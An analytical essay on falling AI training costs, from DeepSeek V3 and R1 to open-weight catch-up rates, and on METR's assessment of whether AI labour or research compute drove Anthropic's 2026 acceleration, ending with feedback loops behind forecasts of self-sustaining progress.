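DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the computation needed. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 H800s, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

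DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model it built by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a trial version, R1-Zero, which wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, for 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages that included worked examples.

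The table shows the chip time that DeepSeek reported for both models, priced at the $2 an hour that it assumed.

| Training stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3, adapting to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1, preparing worked examples | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
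| R1, reinforcement learning | 41,000 | $0.08 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.8 percent as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining, which supports the lower of the two estimates mentioned earlier for DeepSeek's reasoning models.

News reports quoted $5.6 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1. Both figures cover only the chip time of the listed runs, not salaries. R1's figure is in addition to V3's, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. DeepSeek says that V3's figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. R1's figure excludes trials on a smaller model with older chips.

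The dollar figures also assume that DeepSeek rented its chips, but it used its own cluster. Buying the 2,048 chips would cost about $41 million at roughly $20,000 each, a price implied by one estimate of the value of DeepSeek's chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates of V3's total cost from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. If V3's final run took 10 to 23 percent of the compute spending behind it, the range found at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole project used $24 million to $56 million of compute, near the lower end of those estimates.

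In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was stronger in mathematics, slightly weaker than Claude on software engineering, and weaker than both on factual questions in English. V3 looks most impressive next to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chips, eleven times as many hours as V3, for comparable or worse results. But Llama was not an especially efficient model, so V3's apparent advantage depends heavily on which model it is compared with.

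### Amodei's reply

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for much less money, though the savings were far smaller than people had claimed. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was notably better than V3 on many tests, including real-world coding.

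Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be about twofold behind on the scaling curve, meaning that an American company could have matched V3 with about half the compute it had spent on its own model. Multiplying the two gives eightfold, so V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year before. Amodei thought that V3 was "on-trend at best".

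Over the seven to ten months implied by Amodei's dates, a fourfold yearly decline would cut costs 2.2- to 3.2-fold. Allowing for V3's lower capability doubles the expected saving to between 4.5- and 6.3-fold. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is within that range. But the fourfold rate is itself a guess, and Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. If costs fall only twofold a year, the expected saving is 3- to 3.6-fold, and V3 beat the trend by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. That would be very good engineering, but it would hardly change the economics of AI.

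Amodei also cited reports he could not confirm that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. V3's final training run would have used about 4 percent of them. By his estimate, the largest American companies had only two to three times as many chips, so DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from theirs.

R1 impressed him less than V3. Several companies with a strong pretrained model could match OpenAI's o1 while small reinforcement learning budgets still brought large gains, but he expected this period to end as budgets grew. R1's low cost is therefore also evidence for the temporary speed-up from reinforcement learning.

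### Later cases

Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-4's compute, and gives it 148.2 points on the ECI. The table compares Kimi K2.5 and a 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 with American models that had reached similar scores.

| Cheaper model | FLOP | ECI | Earlier model | FLOP | ECI | Months between | Compute saved |
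|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | 3 | 8-fold |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 6 | 11-fold |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | 6.5 | 86-fold |

Epoch AI labels the FLOP figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the uncertainty in each ECI score is larger than the differences between the paired models. Even if every number were exact, Kimi K2.5's compute advantage would look eight times as large against Grok 4 as against GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with relatively little compute. American companies can also train models with relatively little compute. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which has an ECI score of 140.8.

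Comparing one developer's models over time avoids having to choose a rival for the comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146.5, 4.3 points above the May version of R1, and Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was only 5 percent higher. At a k of 4, DeepSeek's software became about 2.8 times as efficient in six months, a rate of sevenfold a year. Some of this gain may have come from reinforcement learning compute that the estimate omits.

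### An estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year

In December 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated how fast the cost of catching up falls. It used Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The method has four steps:

1. Set a threshold every five points on the index.
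2. For each threshold, list the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Its slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that level.
4. Combine the slopes of the different thresholds into one rate.

How the team combines its lines of evidence makes a large difference. Weighting each line by how reliable the team judges it to be gives an average of 57-fold a year, which the team rounds to 60. The median is 16-fold. The lines that counted towards the average ranged from about 9-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The team's best guess, which also draws on earlier research, is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2- to 200-fold. The team previously believed the figure was threefold.

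As a check, the team compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, an eleventh as much as Qwen2.5-72B, and beat it about seven and a half months later. At a 60-fold yearly rate, an elevenfold saving would take seven months. Higher running costs offset part of the saving in training compute, though. The newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens to take the tests, and running the index at typical prices cost $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

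One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Many people believe that Meta and xAI used huge amounts of compute on these models to make up for inefficient methods. When such a model reaches a threshold first, the next one to reach it looks like a breakthrough even if its methods are ordinary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold as Grok 3 with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, but it did so only about a week later, too soon for a tenfold gain in the field's efficiency to be plausible. The critic proposed estimating catch-up with Llama or Grok separately from catch-up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

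When the team reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The rates at three thresholds that neither model had influenced were also 16- to 26-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought it significant that one or two models could move the average that much, and preferred the median.

Other objections to the method remain. Later models have had more chance to train on material that resembles the tests, and reasoning models score higher partly because they use more compute on each answer. Because the method picks the model that used the least compute at each performance level, a single compute estimate that is far too low can determine the trend. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200-fold, until the team corrected some of Epoch AI's figures. Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method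 and got estimates from 2- to 400-fold, with a median near tenfold. They considered it less reliable than their main approach.

Still, the two sides ended up close together. Both thought threefold was too low an estimate of the drop in compute needed to catch up. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65 on the index in September 2025, using 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The team predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would match that score with a twentieth of the compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth.

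### Why catching up costs less than leading

A leading company uses compute on ideas that fail as well as on the one that works. Suppose it tests ten ideas at 5 units of compute each, finds one that works, and uses it in a final run of 20 units, for a total of 70. A follower that knows which idea worked can skip the other nine tests. If it trains a year later with better chips and data, it may need only 5 units for the test and 5 for the final run. Someone comparing only the final runs would see a fourfold gain in efficiency, although nobody's research has become more productive.

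Companies behind the frontier can learn a lot without inside information. DeepSeek published its designs and training recipe, and any company can copy them. Knowing that something is possible also helps companies decide which direction to fund. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, describes a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others identify the main advance, reproduce it and close the gap.

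If followers need fewer experiments, their final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's share is about twice OpenAI's, which fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive.

A follower can also train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. These answers show the model being trained how to solve a problem, whereas reinforcement learning only scores its attempts. DeepSeek did this with its own models, training V3 on reasoning from an early R1-series model and releasing small models trained on R1's output. Scientific American reports that OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. Amodei took no position on such claims. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason running a model of a given quality gets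 cheaper each year, since every improvement in the largest models passes down to the small ones.

Finally, people mostly notice the followers that succeed. *Buy versus Build an LLM* includes Apertus-70B, which took about 6 million H200 hours to train on roughly as many tokens as V3. That is twice V3's chip time, on newer chips, yet Apertus rarely comes up in discussions of how cheap AI has become. Studying only the cheapest model at each level shows what the best followers can do, but it makes the typical follower look more efficient than it is.

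### How far behind the followers are

Most of these cheap models are *open-weight*, meaning the developer publishes the parameters and anyone can download and run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at about three months.

The two measures from May do not quite agree, because 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Records rise in jumps, which may explain part of the difference. The gap in points is about what we would expect from a difference in compute. If k is 4, a follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the training compute would trail by about 9 points. The companies' resources differ at least tenfold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten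 times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The gap also appears to be almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot easily train for, as on public ones.

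In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that a new Moonshot model rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Both could be right, since a model can match the leaders on general benchmarks while it is still half a year behind in a specialised skill. The Moonshot model is evidence of a short lag, but without a figure for its training compute, we can learn little from it about cost.

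### Falling costs and returns at the frontier

The cheap models are good evidence that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls several-fold each year. Estimates of the speed range from Amodei's guess of fourfold to MIRI's median of 16-fold, with DeepSeek's own improvement at sevenfold. Even at fourfold, a model that costs $100 million to train today could cost about $6 million in two years.

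In the middle case of the growth account, software at the frontier must have improved about 12-fold a year after April 2024 to explain the faster rise in scores. MIRI's median is close to that, but it doesn't confirm the figure because the two rates measure different things. The growth account estimates how much more the leaders get from their own compute. MIRI's rate also includes what followers gain from the leaders' published ideas and from training on their models, which doesn't help a company that is already in front.

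The catch-up data also lack a reliable earlier baseline. MIRI's figures start with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the threefold estimate for earlier years covers only pretraining, so the 3 and the 16 differ in what they measure as well as in the years they cover. Within MIRI's data, the four lines that start with GPT-4 show rates of 9- to 70-fold, while the next four, which start between July 2024 and January 2025, show 17- to 210-fold. This might mean that catching up has sped up, but the later lines cover a year or less, and short lines that start with an expensive record-setting model tend to be steep.

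V3 fits this reading. By Amodei's calculation, its cost is in line with an existing downward trend, and his fourfold rate already applied in 2023, before scores began to rise faster. He expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's improvements and spend the savings on larger models, as they had done with savings from their own improvements. That would make the best models somewhat better if DeepSeek's methods also work at a hundred times V3's compute.

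If better methods had become productive enough to replace compute, a company with little compute should have overtaken the leaders by now. But according to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

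## Was the 2026 speed-up at Anthropic due to compute or to AI labour?

If AI labour has begun to speed up AI research, the effect should appear first at the leading laboratories, which have the strongest models and the most chips to run them on. In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers look for this effect in its own data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and a dispute followed over the cause.

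### A larger model in April

The first sign of a speed-up was Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic described the model in April 2026, its AECI score was well above the trend line for the company's earlier models. Anthropic had made a gain in about two months that would normally take half a year or more. It credited human research for the advances it could identify. It also judged that AI sped up its research overall by "well short of" twofold, as METR (2026) noted in July.

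A larger training run is a simpler explanation. Todd guessed from the model's price that it was about five times as large as its predecessors. If its training compute also grew fivefold, the earlier estimates of k (4 to 6.5 index points per unit of natural log) imply a gain of 6.4 to 10.5 points. That is five and a half to nine months of progress at 14 points a year, which could account for the whole jump.

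Training compute at the frontier normally grows four- to fivefold a year. A company that takes a year's growth in one step will show a sudden gain and then little change until its next large run, with no change in its long-run trend. Distinguishing such a step from a faster trend requires results from later models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three stronger models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November.

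### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes those three models. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and training efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written and figures for spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff, though some especially sensitive topics were off limits.

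METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

Almost all of the baseline period falls after April 2024, when Epoch AI's index began to rise faster. The speed-up at Anthropic therefore comes on top of the 2024 one, and the two may have different causes.

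The unreleased models affect the result. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Epoch AI's index of public models shows no second bend up to June 2026. The evidence for one therefore comes from scores that Anthropic supplied on its own version of the index, and some of those scores are for models that nobody outside the company can test.

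METR says its estimate may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers a program can check, where AI has improved most. It says the estimate may instead be too low because it saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that the index sometimes understates growth in what models achieve in practice.

Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it was. For example, if its score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, growth appears to have sped up 1.9 times. Measured against a normal pace of 13 points for the earlier period, the speed-up would be only about 1.5 times.

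The finding is somewhat more credible because METR had written that a large acceleration would be surprising, since returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in his newsletter, thezvi, that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

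### METR's case for AI labour

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the speed-up, because it had not begun to grow faster. This weakens the explanation based on Mythos. That model may well have needed an unusually large training run, but over the whole year Anthropic's training compute apparently kept growing at its earlier rate while its models' scores improved faster than before.

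METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026 came from AI labour, although it calls that figure very uncertain. The share was lower at first, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the argument that rapid hiring, a lot of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted so long.

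That argument is weaker than it seems, because a single discovery may speed up progress for more than a year. Reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and the public index was still rising at the faster pace 21 months later. If Anthropic made a similar discovery in late 2025, it could still be speeding up progress in October 2026 without any contribution from AI labour.

METR may have had better reasons that the public can't see. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR accepts that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the redacted evidence were unsure how to combine it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

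Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes would be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not endorse a precise number, saying, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

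### Training compute is not research compute

METR ruled out only faster growth of training compute, but news reports often shortened this to the claim that more compute was not the cause. Experiments use a different and much larger pool of chips, and Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this pool explains a large part of the speed-up.

Tadepalli starts from the point that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and that chips are of little use without good ideas to test. He uses a model by Greenblatt to express this:

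software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research labour here includes people and AI. The left side is the speed at which software improves. Both inputs are measured relative to their earlier trend, because the old pace already needed inputs that grew every year. The table shows several ways to raise the speed.

| Change | Research labour | Research compute | Speed of software progress |
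|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | ×2 | ×1 | ×1.46 |
| Labour alone doubles the speed | ×3.5 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Compute alone doubles the speed | ×1 | ×4.7 | ×2 |
| Twice as much of both | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |

Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers twice as productive. They now produce twice as many ideas to test, so each extra chip for experiments brings about 1.46 times as much progress as before. If chip prices stay the same, Anthropic should buy more chips until an extra one brings only as much progress as it used to. In this model, that happens when research compute has also doubled.

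In that case the pace has doubled, and the exponents give each input's share of the increase on a logarithmic scale, which is 55 percent for labour and 45 percent for compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 percent that METR credited to AI, which gives 44 percent for AI labour and 36 percent for research compute. The other 20 percent remains attributed to whatever other causes METR had in mind.

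The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how much research compute Anthropic really added. The next table varies that assumption.

| Research compute, when AI doubles research labour | Share of AI labour | Share of research compute | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on its old trend | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Rises to 1.4 times the trend | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Rises to twice the trend | 44% | 36% | 20% |

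AI's share falls below half only if research compute rises to at least 1.7 times its trend. In this model, a company would stop short of that if the cost of an extra chip rose by about 15 percent with each doubling of research compute. Rents for AI chips rose 30 percent within four months in early 2026, so a constant price is a doubtful assumption. Anthropic can also move chips to research from serving customers, but it then loses revenue.

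Other considerations favour Tadepalli. Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly in 2026, so it could afford more research compute whether or not AI had made its researchers more productive. The exponents may also give labour too much weight. An earlier calculation for a leading laboratory put the weight of compute at two-thirds, which would reduce AI's share to 27 percent. Company accounts don't resolve this, because Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from Anthropic's other spending. If researchers and compute are complements, as one side of the substitution dispute holds, a company that gains labour has even more reason to buy compute.

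Some of the interviews support the same conclusion. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". If the quotation is accurate, the researcher was in the situation where extra experiments help most. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. We'd expect this if the company can add research compute whenever it needs more, but also if its researchers needed few extra experiments.

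None of this shows that research compute grew faster. If Anthropic spent on compute all year at the rate the press expected for the second quarter of 2026, its spending would be 3.5 times the 2025 figure, after growing 2.7-fold in 2025. With that much growth in the total, research compute could easily have risen above its trend. But customers' use of Claude also grew enormously, and serving them may have taken most of the new chips.

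Tadepalli may also subtract research compute twice. METR had data on Anthropic's compute, and it may already have counted extra experiments among the non-AI causes that make up the remaining 20 percent. In that case, AI labour's share stays at 80 percent. Outsiders can't check whether METR did this, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure.

### Two questions with different answers

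METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because credit can be divided in different ways. Suppose Anthropic added research compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive. Without AI assistance, the extra chips would no longer be worth their price, and the gains from both compute and AI labour would disappear. If credit is measured by what would be lost without AI, then AI is responsible for the whole 80 percent.

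If a regulator held research compute to its old trend while Anthropic kept its AI assistance, labour would still double, but the pace would rise 1.46-fold instead of twofold. By this test, research compute is responsible for a large part of the speed-up, even though AI was the reason for buying it. Tadepalli has this case in mind when he argues that his result favours rules that restrict research compute.

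The problem of how to count AI labour also applies to the extra chips. An analyst can correctly treat them as a separate input or as a consequence of better AI, but the two treatments answer different questions and need separate figures.

### Software must have sped up more than the index

Greenblatt's model covers the speed of software progress, but METR's 1.9 applies to the growth of the whole capability index, which also depends on training compute. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, all the extra speed had to come from software.

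In the middle case of the growth account, training compute grew fourfold per year after April 2024 and software efficiency grew 12-fold per year. Software therefore supplied 64 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. For software alone to make total progress 1.9 times as fast, it would have to improve 2.4 times as fast as before. That would take 4.9 times the research labour if research compute stayed on its trend, or 2.4 times as much of both research labour and research compute.

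The same calculation implies that software efficiency at Anthropic rose almost 400-fold in a year, which is hard to believe. With a k of 6.5 instead of 4, the rise is about 23-fold. So either a given increase in effective compute now brings many more index points than the Llama models suggest, or the AECI overstates how much faster the company is progressing.

A direct measure of software efficiency would be more informative, and Anthropic showed investors something close to one in November 2026, before its shares went on sale. A slide described in Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) plots the "compute multiplier" for pretraining on code from July 2024 to October 2026. Tom Brown, another co-founder, explained that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that successive multipliers accumulate.

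The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady progress would appear as a straight line. Jacob Coxon, who says he resigned from Anthropic in September, reads the line as curving upwards, which would mean efficiency is improving at a rising rate. He thinks Mythos fits that curve and that Anthropic could already retrain it with a fraction of the original compute. This is consistent with the guess about a larger training run, since a company can use a lot of compute to train a model and later find ways to train it with less.

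The axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, the positions of the points are based on internal approximations and are purely illustrative. Omar Khattab, a researcher at MIT, argued that the footnote leaves the chart without content. A former Anthropic employee replied that such footnotes are routine legal language and that people should take the chart seriously. Even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't show why the multiplier rose, because human ideas, AI labour and more experiments would all raise it.

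### What staff report about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for the effect of AI on their work. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the company's best model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

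Greenblatt's model allows a rough check. If research labour were 12 times its trend level and research compute had not risen, software would progress 3.9 times as fast and the whole index would rise about 2.9 times as fast, which is the top of METR's range. Any increase in research compute would push the prediction above that range. The best estimate of the speed-up, 1.9, fits a 2.4- to 4.9-fold gain in labour, so the polls probably exaggerate the average gain at least twofold.

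Anthropic had earlier reported that its staff considered themselves about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, which led to a similar argument. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt took this claim to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each actual hour, without tiring, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. He thought this very unlikely. Someone who writes code four times as fast but spends most of the day on other things becomes far less than four times as productive.

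People also confuse doing a task faster with producing more value. Someone may use AI to make a chart in a tenth of the time it would otherwise take, but the chart may be worth very little if they would never have made it without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its own survey in May.

Experiments give a further reason for caution. In a trial with open-source software developers that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the working time of newly recruited participants by only about 4 percent, with an interval that included no effect. Some developers reported very large gains, but such reports had proved unreliable in an earlier trial. The estimate may be too low, because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. These trials used 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect at Anthropic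 a year later.

Anthropic's February risk report used similar answers from a staff survey to argue that the risk was low. In its May review of the report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. It would be inconsistent to dismiss staff estimates when they are reassuring and accept them when they are alarming.

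Code output is easier to count than productivity, but it is a poor measure of research. In the earlier July note, a METR researcher started from an eightfold increase in code per researcher at Anthropic and inferred that researchers had become more than twice as productive. Some of the extra code may contribute nothing to research, for example because people enjoy producing it. The same researcher guessed that research as a whole would reach twice its normal speed once individual researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, and that this could happen within about a year. The table above also gives 3.5 for labour alone.

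### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does, without asking people how fast they feel. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means doing the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their judgement affect the result.

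Even if the 26 percent is accurate, it implies only a modest speed-up. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work without using any of people's time, and people spent all their hours on the other 74 percent, about 1.35 times as much work would get done as before. With research compute on its old trend, software would progress only 1.18 times as fast. The effect would be larger if Claude got far more done on its share of the work than people used to, and smaller if much of what it led was work nobody would have bothered to do without it.

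Most of AI's contribution must therefore come from helping with work that people still lead. Staff interviewed by METR also described AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

The timing also means that AI-led research cannot explain the start of the speed-up, and METR reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in October 2025, and in February 2026 Claude still led almost none of the research. AI help with coding was already widespread by then and may have contributed.

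### Anthropic's own twofold test

The dispute matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. The company plans to have stronger protections against model theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reaches that threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had done so.

Anthropic's estimates then moved closer to two. The documentation for Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the later figure for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR separately reviewed the August report, a private version of it and other internal data. According to KSL, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the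 threshold.

The best estimate of 1.9 is not enough to tell whether the pace has doubled. METR's main figure uses the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace. The ratio would be lower if Anthropic had a faster sustained spell within or before those months. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also allows a speed-up clearly below two.

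The policy also requires AI to be the plausible cause. If Anthropic's research compute rose only because AI had made experiments more valuable, the extra progress would reasonably count as caused by AI. If the company expanded its compute mainly because it had more money, much of the speed-up would be ordinary growth in inputs, and the speed-up due to AI might be well below twofold.

Anthropic could narrow down the answer with figures it already collects. Its September page proposes that laboratories regularly publish how they divide their compute. If Anthropic published its split and total compute for October 2025 and October 2026, readers could see how far its research compute rose above the earlier trend and choose the right row of Tadepalli's calculation. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands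 against the threshold.

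## Why does the answer matter for forecasts of self-sustaining acceleration?

METR credits AI labour with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but we still don't know what would happen if the company stopped adding chips and staff. Progress might fade within a year or two, or each better model might help build the next one so well that the pace keeps rising, which is self-sustaining acceleration. Forecasts differ widely because forecasters disagree about how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress, and the cause of the past speed-up is the best available evidence on that.

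### The loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops by which better AI can lead to still better AI: through software, chip technology and chip production. Cunningham and colleagues add another that runs through money.

| Loop | How it works | Outside money needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Better AI finds better training methods, which produce better AI on the same chips | None, once the chips are running | Time to train a new model |
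| Revenue | Better AI brings in more sales and investment, which pay for more chips and data | From customers and investors | About one to two years |
| Chip design | Better AI designs faster chips, so a dollar buys more compute | To manufacture and buy the new chips | Longer than for software |
| Chip production | Better AI helps to build more and cheaper chip factories | Very large investments | Several years |

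Only the software loop can run on a fixed budget. The revenue loop already operates at individual companies, where a better model increases sales and pays for more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the labs' money comes from investors rather than customers. Better models also attract investment, so this money is partly a product of the loop, but investors can also pull out because interest rates rise or a rival fails.

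A company's software feedback loop may be too weak to speed up progress alone but strong enough when combined with similar loops in chip design and chip production. Forethought therefore distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from one that also needs better chip designs and one that needs more factories as well. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Simulated growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years.

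Such results depend on how easily AI can replace people in the remaining work. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that if some tasks still need people, a huge supply of AI workers lowers the value of each extra one, and growth trails off. Automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. Even then, an economy only slightly above the threshold may need many decades before output visibly takes off.

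### A forecast without the software loop

Whitfill and colleagues leave out the software loop on purpose. Their assumption that only research compute limits software progress rules out self-sustaining acceleration through software from the start, as they acknowledge. Their derivation has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute. Its growth is therefore γ × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent.
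2. Software efficiency follows the idea production equation, with research compute as the only input. Once progress is steady, software efficiency grows r times as fast as research compute.
3. If training compute and research compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows at γ × (1 + r) times that rate.

Growth again means the logarithm of the yearly multiple. Both the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been constant too, and the horizon's growth must be proportional to compute growth.

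Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and use an r of about 0.95. With these values, the horizon's exponential growth rate is 0.89 times that of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold and doubles about every seven months, as it did until 2025. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon doubles about every 14 months.

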